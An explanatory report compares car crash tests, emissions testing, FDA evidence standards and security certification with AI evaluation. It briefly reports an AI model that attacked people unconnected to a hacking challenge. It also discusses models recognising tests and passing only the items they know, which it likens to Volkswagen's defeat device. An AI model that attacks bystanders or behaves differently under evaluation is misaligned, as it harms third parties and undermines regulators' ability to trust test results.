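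UK AISI also turned the incident into a repeatable test. In each of the test's 100 simulated scenarios, a model works on a hacking challenge and could attack people unconnected to the challenge. The institute has run the test on eight models, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

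## What happened when cars were built to pass the test?

Carmakers strengthened the parts of their cars that crash tests measured, and drivers of cars that scored well were less likely to die in real crashes. But some carmakers left untested parts weak, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met emissions limits only in the laboratory. Researchers found both problems by measuring what the official tests did not. Crash testers had years to respond because a crash test can stay useful for a decade or more.

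### Who writes the tests

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, writes the legal minimum standards for new cars. It also runs the New Car Assessment Program, which awards cars up to five stars for safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by motor insurers, began its own crash tests in 1995 to fill gaps in the government's testing. Euro NCAP, whose members include European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, publishes star ratings in Europe.

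| | Who writes the test | What a bad result means | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US legal standards** | NHTSA | The carmaker may not sell the car | Formal rulemaking, often on orders from Congress |
| **US star ratings** | NHTSA | Fewer stars | Public notices, usually after consultation |
| **IIHS ratings** | IIHS engineers | A poor rating and no award | When crash data show a gap |
| **Euro NCAP ratings** | Euro NCAP | Fewer stars | Every three years |

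The legal standards are the slowest to change. Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for a rule on automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. IIHS has rated such systems since 2013. The rule would take effect 18 years after that, though it is stricter than IIHS's first test.

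Ratings can change faster than legal standards because they do not stop anyone from selling a car. They can also prepare the way for a law. IIHS began testing roof strength in 2009, and between 2013 and 2017 the government phased in a legal standard similar to what IIHS required for a good rating.

### The small-overlap test

In IIHS's original frontal test, 40 per cent of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. By 2012 virtually every new car earned "good", the best of four ratings, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS had looked for the reason in a 2009 study of crashes involving good-rated cars. IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* (2019) reports that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats involved only a small part of the car's front end.

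When a car's front corner hits a tree or a pole, the object can miss the main structures that absorb crash energy, so the force goes into the wheel, the suspension and the passenger compartment. In 2012, IIHS therefore introduced a test in which only 25 per cent of the car's width hits a rigid barrier. The *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2012) allows an error of one kilometre per hour in the speed and one percentage point in the overlap, so carmakers knew almost exactly what their cars would face.

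IIHS started with 11 luxury and near-luxury cars, which tend to get new safety features early. WGBH's *Luxury cars do poorly in new type of crash test* (2012) lists two good ratings, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, with the Audi A4 and Mercedes-Benz C-Class among the poor. IIHS's president, Adrian Lund, said most carmakers designed their vehicles to "ace" the two existing frontal tests, one run by IIHS and the other by NHTSA. One of the two cars rated good was a Volvo, and Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings* notes that Volvo had run its own similar tests since the late 1980s. The following year, IIHS tested 13 small SUVs, and only the 2014 Subaru Forester earned a good rating (Michigan Public, 2013).

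Carmakers responded quickly. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. But IIHS had tested only the driver's side. For *Small overlap gap* (2016), IIHS engineers ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
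| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. With their bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. The Forester, the best performer of 2013, looked symmetrical but was also much weaker on the passenger's side. IIHS suspects that Subaru used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side, which nobody could have seen by inspecting the car.

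Some of the differences have innocent explanations. The gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be due to chance, and steering and pedal supports naturally brace the driver's side. IIHS had also encouraged carmakers to fix that side first if that let them improve more models sooner, since cars don't always carry a passenger.

A further check suggests that the tests shaped the cars. IIHS ran the older 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car, where American passengers sit. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had less reason to make both sides equally strong against it.

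IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. Ten of the 13 midsize cars in the first group earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None was rated marginal or poor for structure, but in five of the 13 the airbags protected the passenger's head inconsistently. IIHS could not test every model in time, so it let carmakers submit video and data from their own tests, which its staff would rate and occasionally audit. By 2023 nearly every car IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

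### Replacing tests that every car passes

Crash tests saturate too, and the remedy has been a harder version of the same test.

| IIHS test | First results | Before the update | First results after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | About 1 in 5 good (2003) | 99 per cent good (2019) | 1 of 20 small SUVs good (2021) |
| Frontal, 40 per cent overlap | Most marginal or poor (1995) | All good (2022) | 2 of 15 small SUVs good (2022) |

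For the side test, IIHS raised the speed of the moving barrier from 31 to 37 miles per hour and its weight from 3,300 to 4,200 pounds, close to that of a modern midsize SUV. Together, the changes increased the barrier's energy by 82 per cent. In the first results, published in IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021), 20 small SUVs that had all earned a good rating in the old test ranged from good to poor in the new one. Midsize SUVs later did much better.

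For the frontal test, IIHS kept the speed and the barrier and put a second dummy in the back seat. Carmakers had added airbags and advanced seat belts to front seats but often not to back seats. In cars from model year 2007 onwards, people wearing seat belts had a 46 per cent higher risk of fatal injury in the back than in the front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). Nine of the 15 small SUVs got a poor rating in the new test. In 2024 IIHS adjusted the scoring, and the RAV4 fell from acceptable to marginal although the car had not changed. GPT-5's time horizon similarly moved when METR enlarged its suite.

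These updates took a long time. Most cars had been earning good ratings in the original frontal test since before 2006, so buyers had learned little from it for at least 16 years. IIHS was running research crashes for the harder side test in April 2019, published the first ratings in October 2021 and did not plan to make the new test a condition of its awards until 2023.

The US star ratings have had the same problem for longer. NHTSA began frontal tests in 1979, and by the mid-2000s nearly all new cars were earning four or five stars in them. NHTSA made the programme harder for model year 2011 and added a test in which the car hits a pole sideways. That was the last major upgrade. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls the ratings a "participation trophy" because nearly all manufacturers earn four or five stars.

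In late 2024 NHTSA announced a pedestrian protection test and checks on four more driver-assistance technologies, all for model year 2026. Carmakers asked for at least another year because they had less than a year's notice and the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedure. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) accepted much of this and postponed the changes to model year 2027. The agency also wanted time to try the new procedures on existing cars and correct any errors. In the first pedestrian results, which NHTSA released on 18 September 2026, 102 models from ten manufacturers met the criteria.

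Other changes are further off. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed a new timetable running to 2035, which would delay its updated crash protection and overall ratings by two years, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026). NHTSA also proposed dropping two old tests because it believes they have achieved their goals. According to PolicyRisk's summary, one of them, a side airbag test, would also be dropped because its results were hard to reproduce and had shown no correlation with real injuries.

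Euro NCAP avoids some of this delay by revising its tests on a schedule, which it says will be every three years (Euro NCAP, 2025). Carmakers know when the next change is due, and Euro NCAP does not have to wait for evidence that the old test has failed. Its 2026 protocols are the largest revision since it introduced the overall rating in 2009, and group tests into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. WardsAuto reports that Euro NCAP also made its crash barrier heavier this year to match Europe's heavier cars.

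### Did the tests save lives?

IIHS has compared its ratings with what happened in real crashes. The results, collected in IIHS (2025), favour good-rated vehicles in every case.

| Test | What IIHS compared | Risk in a good-rated vehicle, against a poor-rated one |
|---|---|---|
| Original frontal, 40 per cent overlap | Driver deaths in head-on crashes with a similar vehicle | 46% lower |
| Original side | Driver deaths in left-side crashes | 70% lower |
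| Roof strength | Driver deaths and serious injuries in rollovers | 34% lower |
| Small overlap, driver's side | Driver deaths in all frontal crashes | 12% lower |

The small-overlap figure looks modest partly because US crash databases do not identify small-overlap crashes, so IIHS had to count every frontal crash. If small-overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the rating made no difference in the others, a 12 per cent fall in deaths overall would mean a fall of nearly half in small-overlap deaths. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) also reports that the risk was 11 per cent lower with an acceptable rating and 5 per cent lower with a marginal one. A good rating therefore reduced the risk only slightly more than an acceptable one.

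These comparisons are between cars people chose to buy, and IIHS has an interest in showing that its programme works. In the small-overlap study, it adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, but better-rated cars may also have been safer in ways the test did not measure.

The side test has stronger support. IIHS (2019) describes a study that compared ten of the test's measurements with driver deaths in real left-side crashes and found that all ten were correlated with the risk of death. For example, the risk was 3 per cent higher for each extra centimetre that the pillar between the doors moved inwards in the test. IIHS could therefore make the test harder while keeping the same dummies and similar measurements.

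### Volkswagen's diesel engines

A car's steel frame behaves the same way in a crash test as in any other crash, but its engine software can behave differently in an emissions test than on the road. Regulators used to check exhaust emissions by running a car on rollers in a laboratory at a published schedule of speeds. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected this test from the steering wheel position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

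Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit on laboratory rollers. A BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which showed that a diesel car could comply on the road.

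The measurements did not reveal the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled its cars, but California's regulator tested them again and found little improvement. In September 2015, the company admitted to using the software, after American regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

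The gap between laboratory and road emissions extended well beyond Volkswagen. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that diesel cars built to Euro 6, then Europe's latest standard, emitted on average about seven times the limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road. A carmaker could produce a large gap without secretly detecting the test, by tuning the engine for the narrow range of speeds and temperatures used in the laboratory.

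The European Commission began work on a road test in 2011, before the scandal. Since September 2017 new types of car have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test as well as the laboratory one. Testers fit portable equipment and drive for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. For new types this fell to 1.43 times, about 114 milligrams, in 2020, and regulators have since lowered it again. The rules still restrict conditions such as temperature and altitude, but the sequence of speeds differs on every drive, so a carmaker cannot tune the engine to it.

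### How far the comparison with AI holds

The passenger-side results show what happens when carmakers design for a specific test. IIHS exposed the weakness by running a close variant of its own test, and an AI authority could do the same with unannounced test items.

Volkswagen's software resembles evaluation awareness, except that engineers wrote it on purpose, while a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Measuring behaviour in real use helps in both cases, but it works best for frequent behaviour. A diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides throughout a drive, so two hours on the road are enough to measure them. If a model gave useful help with a biological weapon in one of every 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million conversations would miss it about nine times in ten.

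AI regulators also have no equivalent of the crash records that IIHS used to validate its side test. Thousands of people die in car crashes every year, so researchers can check whether fewer people die in cars with better scores. AI has caused no comparable series of disasters, so nobody can check in the same way whether OpenAI's preliminary biology thresholds are in the right place.

The largest difference is the pace of change. A car that protected its driver in a given collision in 1995 would do so in the same collision today, and the traffic around it changes only slowly. IIHS made its side barrier 27 per cent heavier after 18 years, and it took 30 months to get from research crashes to the first ratings in the new side test. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 80-fold in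 those 30 months. People can also give the same model new tools or use it in a field its testers never considered.

Gaps in test coverage are also more dangerous in AI. An attacker who finds the language or phrasing in which a model's safeguards fail can use it every time. In road crashes, nobody is aiming for a car's weak corner, so small-overlap crashes remained a minority of serious frontal crashes even when most cars were vulnerable to them.

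Saturation also means something different for AI models than for cars, at least in a rule-out test. When 99 per cent of cars earned a good side rating, IIHS had achieved its goal, and the old test still confirmed that a new car met that standard. If 99 per cent of new models solved every exercise in an official hacking test, nearly all of them would have the ability the authority was trying to rule out.

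## Who writes the tests for new medicines?

Drug companies design and pay for most trials of their own products, but they do not decide what counts as proof. In the United States, Congress sets a general standard of evidence, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges each company's trials against it. The core of that standard dates from 1962, and the FDA has since applied it to treatments that did not exist then, such as gene therapies. Official tests of a drug's identity and purity, by contrast, fix the method in advance. In 2007 and 2008, contaminated batches of the blood thinner heparin passed their official test, and hundreds of patients had severe reactions.

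### How the company and the FDA divide the work

| Stage | What the company does | What the FDA does |
|---|---|---|
| **Before human trials** | Tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals | Reviews the plan and can stop the trial from starting |
| **Early trials** | Looks for a suitable dose and signs of benefit | Advises on what the main trials need to show |
| **Main trials** | Designs, pays for and runs them | Can agree to the design in advance, and inspects trial sites |
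| **Application** | Submits the results and the data behind them | Checks the analysis, weighs benefits against risks, and approves or refuses |
| **After approval** | Reports side effects and runs any further studies the FDA requires | Monitors safety and can act against the drug |

A company must provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works. By law, this evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and qualified experts must be able to conclude from it that the drug will do what its label claims. The FDA quotes this legal definition in its draft guide for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

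*Adequate and well-controlled studies*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the purpose of a trial as separating the drug's effect from other influences, such as natural recovery, the placebo effect or biased observation. This requires a suitable comparison group, a fair way of assigning patients to treatments, precautions against bias, a reliable measure of how patients respond and a sound analysis.

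To test a new heart drug, a company might randomly assign 3,000 patients to take either the drug or an identical dummy pill, and count deaths over two years. Neither the patients nor their doctors would know who was taking which. A company with a new eczema cream would choose a different measure and a shorter trial. The same standard covers both, so the FDA doesn't have to write a new test for each medicine.

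The company also bears the burden of proof. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA can refuse a drug if the results show that it is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. The FDA can also refuse a drug if the company did not test its safety adequately by "all methods reasonably applicable". Like the European Union's "state of the art", this standard rises as methods improve.

FDA reviewers can check the company's summary for themselves. Companies submit data on individual patients, which the agency's statisticians can reanalyse, and inspectors can compare those data with the original records at trial sites. For some studies, the FDA can also ask for reserve samples of the drug and refuse approval if it does not get them.

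### Agreeing on a trial before it starts

Because a large trial can take years, a company wants to know beforehand whether the FDA will accept its design. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) describes how to ask. The company normally meets officials first, then submits specific questions and a detailed plan for one trial. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days, but may take longer if it needs outside advice. An agreement covers the features that matter most for approval, such as which patients can join, the dose, the main outcome and the planned analysis. A company may start its trial without an agreement.

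Settling the analysis in advance stops a company from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If the company measures 20 independent outcomes and reports the best, it has about a 40 per cent chance of reporting a success (1 − (1 − 0.025)²⁰). An AI developer gains the same advantage when it tests many versions of a model and submits the one that scores best.

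Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change the agreement only if the company consents in writing or a senior official finds a new scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. New data might show, for example, that the agreed outcome is a poor measure of patients' health. Between 1997 and 2016, the FDA's main drug centre issued more than 1,000 agreements and rescinded fewer than 1 per cent of them.

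An agreement does not guarantee approval, since the results may be poor, but it gives a company much of the legal certainty of a fixed test. It also applies to only one trial, so a mistake in it does not carry over to every later drug.

### The heart drugs that passed the wrong test

The choice of outcome can matter more than anything else in a trial. Patients who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Suppression was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, in this case survival.

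The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether the drugs saved lives. Veeva's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, shows that 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Patients first took the drugs openly. The researchers then randomly assigned only those who had responded well by the surrogate measure, suppression of irregular beats, to a drug or a placebo.

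In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch summarises the final results for those two drugs after an average of 10 months.

| Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

About two-thirds of the deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the trial of the third drug, moricizine, continued with a design revised to enrol patients at higher risk. It also ended early, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

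Doctors could easily have missed the harm without the placebo group, because some deaths are expected after a heart attack. Encainide and flecainide were already on the market when the trial began, so America's sound standard of evidence did not protect patients from a surrogate that experts had trusted too much.

Surrogates can work well when the biology behind them is sound. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and national cancer statistics later showed a large fall in deaths. The FDA now lets validated surrogates support ordinary approval, while those that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, which carries extra conditions. Scores on hacking and virology benchmarks are also surrogates, but they have not been validated.

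### The heparin that passed its official test

A pharmacopoeia is a book of official standards for medicines and their ingredients. Each entry specifies tests and acceptable results, so a pharmacopoeia resembles a regulator-written test suite much more closely than a clinical trial does. In the United States, a non-profit organisation, the US Pharmacopeia, writes the standards and federal law gives them force.

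Manufacturers extract heparin from animal intestines, mostly from pigs. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the official test measured how strongly a sample slowed clotting. The test's writers assumed that an impure sample would be weaker and fail. But the contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, also slowed clotting, so adulterated heparin could pass.

Between late 2007 and early 2008, hundreds of patients given heparin had reactions such as swelling of the face and a sharp fall in blood pressure. Health authorities received several alerts about patients on dialysis, and manufacturers recalled heparin first in the United States and then in Europe. Laboratories found the contaminant by combining several methods, including nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals a molecule's structure, and capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules in an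 electric field. Guerrini and colleagues had identified the contaminant by June 2008, according to *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization*.

The number of deaths is uncertain. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* puts it above 100 in North America alone, while *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions. Neither figure counts deaths proven to be caused by the contaminant. A report can establish that a patient died after receiving heparin, but many of these patients were already seriously ill, so proving this requires further investigation.

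Watching patients would have been an unreliable way to find the contamination. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, think millions of American patients probably received contaminated heparin. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* concludes from the few hundred reported reactions that most people who received the contaminated batches had no reaction. At one Brazilian hospital, researchers found the contaminant in heparin that had caused no allergic reactions.

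This was almost certainly fraud. The contaminant does not occur in nature, and *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* reports evidence that somebody deliberately added such substances early in production. The fixed test worked against accidental impurities, which tend to make heparin weaker, but it failed against a substance that imitated the one property it measured. A model that has learned to refuse only the fraud requests in a known test would pass that test in much the same way.

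The US Pharmacopeia revised its heparin standard in 2008 and again in 2009, adding the methods that had exposed the contaminant. Because genuine heparin has not changed, a stricter test can remain useful for years. Investigators could also use the new methods to retest samples kept from old batches. An AI authority could similarly require developers to preserve each released model so that testers could return to it with better tools.

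### One main trial instead of two

The legal standard leaves the FDA to judge how much evidence is enough. The agency had long asked for two rigorous trials of most new drugs, although the law has explicitly allowed approval on one trial plus supporting evidence since 1997. In February 2026, the agency's commissioner and a senior deputy announced that one trial would become the default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argue that knowledge of how a drug works can now supply much of the confidence that once came from a second trial. They put the cost of one pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million.

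Requiring a second trial makes it less likely that a useless drug passes by luck. At the usual threshold, such a drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one trial and about a 0.06 per cent chance of passing two independent ones. How much this matters depends on how many useless drugs reach the main trial. The table assumes that an effective drug has a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial.

| Drugs entering the main trial that work | Useless share of those that pass one trial | Useless share of those that pass two |
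|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

One trial may therefore be enough for a drug that scientists have good reason to expect will work, but it is a weak safeguard for a drug that seemed unlikely to work. The June draft guide makes a similar distinction. It calls for either a highly persuasive trial or strong supporting evidence, and warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient when scientists understand the disease and drug poorly. It adds that two trials of different designs can be more convincing than two identical ones, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. An AI authority could apply this by comparing results from two differently designed test suites.

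The FDA changed its default in a journal article, without waiting for Congress. This was much faster than NHTSA can usually change a legal standard for cars, but it gave companies and patients less warning. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. The June guide is still a draft and is not binding.

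Other changes have made the agency less predictable. In February it proposed a way to approve treatments tailored to individual patients, based on a plausible account of how they work (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026)). By November it had shelved a fast-review scheme that Makary had launched, and it appeared to have stopped publishing its rejection letters for the time being, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). Those letters help outsiders see whether officials treat similar drugs alike.

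A standard that relies on judgement also needs people to apply it. The FDA has lost more than 3,000 employees under the current health secretary, and its main drug-review division had six leaders between January 2025 and July 2026 (Beasley, *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics*). Prasad and Makary both left in the spring. In November the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies, and companies were finding the agency harder to deal with (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Makary's temporary successor has since resigned too, effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

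Some former officials say politics has influenced decisions. Prasad refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, then accepted the application after the company reportedly took the matter to the White House. The health department denies political interference, and as of July the agency had kept up its pace of approvals. Still, a politician can more easily press an official to reconsider a judgement than change a published pass mark unnoticed.

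*The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that hundreds of required studies were behind schedule. These delays weaken the case for accepting less evidence before approval in exchange for studies afterward. An AI regulator that allowed early release on the condition of later testing could face the same problem.

### How far an evidence standard would suit AI

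A general standard of proof can last much longer than a particular test, because reviewers can apply it to problems its writers never foresaw. Under the FDA's approach to blinding, for example, a trial may not count as evidence at all if the drug's side effects often reveal who is taking it and expectations can influence the main outcome, such as how far a patient walks in six minutes. A similar rule for AI would let officials reject a safety test that the model had recognised as a test, without listing every clue that might reveal one.

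Controlled comparisons can also measure some AI risks. Researchers could randomly assign novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task with or without a model's help, and compare the results. But they could not ethically let anyone make a weapon, so the result would still be a surrogate for the real risk. A special FDA rule lets companies rely on animal studies for drugs against chemical, biological and nuclear hazards when human trials would be unethical, but AI regulators have no equivalent of an animal study for a catastrophic attack.

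Time is a greater obstacle. CAST took 22 months to show that the first two drugs were dangerous. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February, the hacking tasks that AI models can complete would become about 26 times as long over that period. Even the FDA's 45-day review of a trial plan is longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's launch.

Drugs also change less than AI models. A tablet contains the same molecule years after its trial, and a company that wants to sell a new dose or form can often measure drug levels in the blood to show that the earlier evidence still applies. An AI developer can give a model new tools or more computing power overnight, but has no comparable measurement to show that an old safety result still holds.

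The FDA approves each drug for a stated use, so its reviewers can weigh a specific benefit against specific risks. A cancer patient may reasonably accept side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache remedy. A frontier model may help one person write software and another attack a hospital, and the people who benefit are often not the ones who bear the risk. A regulator could set a standard of proof for each dangerous capability, but it would still have to decide how much risk the model's other uses justified.

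Expert review also depends on a regulator's power to refuse approval. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to supply missing data and answer reviewers' questions. The voluntary American framework for testing AI models gives officials no power to keep a model off the market.

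## Why did certified security products still fail?

Governments have certified security products since 1984, usually by checking one version against written requirements, but software may change every month. Approval often came when the product was nearly obsolete, and repairing a certified product could invalidate its certificate. Evaluators also missed serious flaws, including one in Infineon chips that went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations. European financial regulators now also use tests in which hired experts attack a bank's live systems with methods that criminals currently use.

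### The Orange Book and its six classes

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computer systems, which became known as the Orange Book. Government evaluators examined each product and placed it in a class. The counts in the table come from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). Lipner had reviewed the criteria before they were published.

| Class | Main requirement added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
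|---|---|---|
| **C1** | Control access to files by groups of users | 1 |
| **C2** | Control access by individual user and keep an audit record | 32 |
| **B1** | Label all data by sensitivity and enforce rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| **B2** | Model the security rules formally and withstand severe attack testing | 6 |
| **B3** | Keep the security core as small as possible and resistant to tampering | 5 |
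| **A1** | Prove mathematically that the design follows the rules | 4 |

There were 76 evaluations in 15 years, some of them for new versions of the same product. An evaluation could take two or three years, according to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter in the 2008 edition of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. Approved products were therefore usually one or two generations behind those on sale. The department had hoped its standard would create a large commercial market and bring down prices, but the market stayed small because ordinary customers did not want old products.

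Fixed classes also gave vendors less certainty than they expected. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's access-control product RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 evaluators put it in C1. Discussions at the time centred on RACF's failure to guarantee that a new file would contain no data left over from deleted ones. Later disputes were harder to foresee. For example, the criteria required controls on "named objects", and vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether a communication channel between two programs counted as one. An online forum about such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book asked for very little documentation in those classes.

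Meanwhile, organisations were connecting their computers to networks. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were meant for standalone machines. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and Lipner concludes that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. He gives the Orange Book some credit because most operating systems now have the features that C2 required, though vendors might have added them anyway.

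### Letting the vendor write the target

European countries had developed a rival scheme in which the vendor arranged and paid for the evaluation. In the 1990s, the United States and its allies replaced their national schemes with an international standard, the Common Criteria, which kept the European practice of having vendors pay. Accredited laboratories do most of the evaluations, and national authorities issue the certificates.

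Under the Common Criteria, security requirements vary by product. A protection profile sets the requirements for a whole class of products, such as firewalls or smartcards. A security target describes a single product, including the functions the laboratory will examine and the conditions in which customers should use it. For example, a profile might require every firewall to log blocked connections and resist attacks from the internet. The target for one company's firewall would specify how version 4.2 does this, and might include the assumption that only trustworthy staff can reach the machine. The vendor writes the target. Anyone can propose a profile, and vendors often write those too.

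The laboratory checks the product against its target, so a vendor can make the evaluation easier by narrowing the target. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera that was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network connection. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), from a later edition of Anderson's textbook, mentions certified fax machines that do not encrypt faxes, because they only have to behave as a fax machine should.

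Certificates also carry an assurance level from 1 to 7, based on how rigorously the laboratory examined the product. Janovsky and colleagues used software to match 5,356 certificates with a US database of known vulnerabilities. They found 362 products with at least one known vulnerability, and 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities had become public after certification. Products with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average (a correlation of −0.28) but not detectably fewer (−0.02). The comparison excludes smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database. It also cannot show that rigorous evaluation made the vulnerabilities less severe, since companies that pay for it may already write better software.

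The new scheme was still slow. Evaluation takes six months to a year on average, according to *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022). Of the people surveyed, 61 per cent thought this was too long given a product's lifespan. One respondent complained that the approved release was years old by the time the certificate arrived. Kash reported much the same complaint in *Faulty criteria* (2007).

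Anderson's chapter adds that vendors look for the most lenient laboratory, and that some countries are much stricter than others. An evaluation in Germany may cost three times as much as one in Hungary. In 2014 the US authorities decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. They switched to narrow tests of particular features, which are easier to repeat but give a buyer less information about whether the whole system is secure.

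### The queue for FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. Accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner check the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. Federal agencies must use certified modules when they encrypt sensitive data.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | FIPS 140-2 is published |
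| March 2019 | The US government approves its successor, FIPS 140-3 |
| September 2020 | NIST starts accepting modules for validation under FIPS 140-3 |
| June 2024 | NIST starts issuing two-year interim certificates to reduce the queue |
| 21 September 2026 | Last day on which agencies may choose FIPS 140-2 modules for new systems |

FIPS 140-2 was in place for 18 years before the government approved its replacement, FIPS 140-3, and the changeover took another seven and a half years. Under FIPS 140-2, laboratories did not have to test whether a module leaked secrets through its power use or timing. Encryption Consulting notes that FIPS 140-3 added such tests at the higher security levels.

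Old certificates are retired to a historical list, but agencies can keep using the modules they cover in existing systems, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. Many replacements were not ready. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, reported that 614 products had full FIPS 140-3 certificates in July 2026, while 285 modules were under review and 234 were still in laboratory testing.

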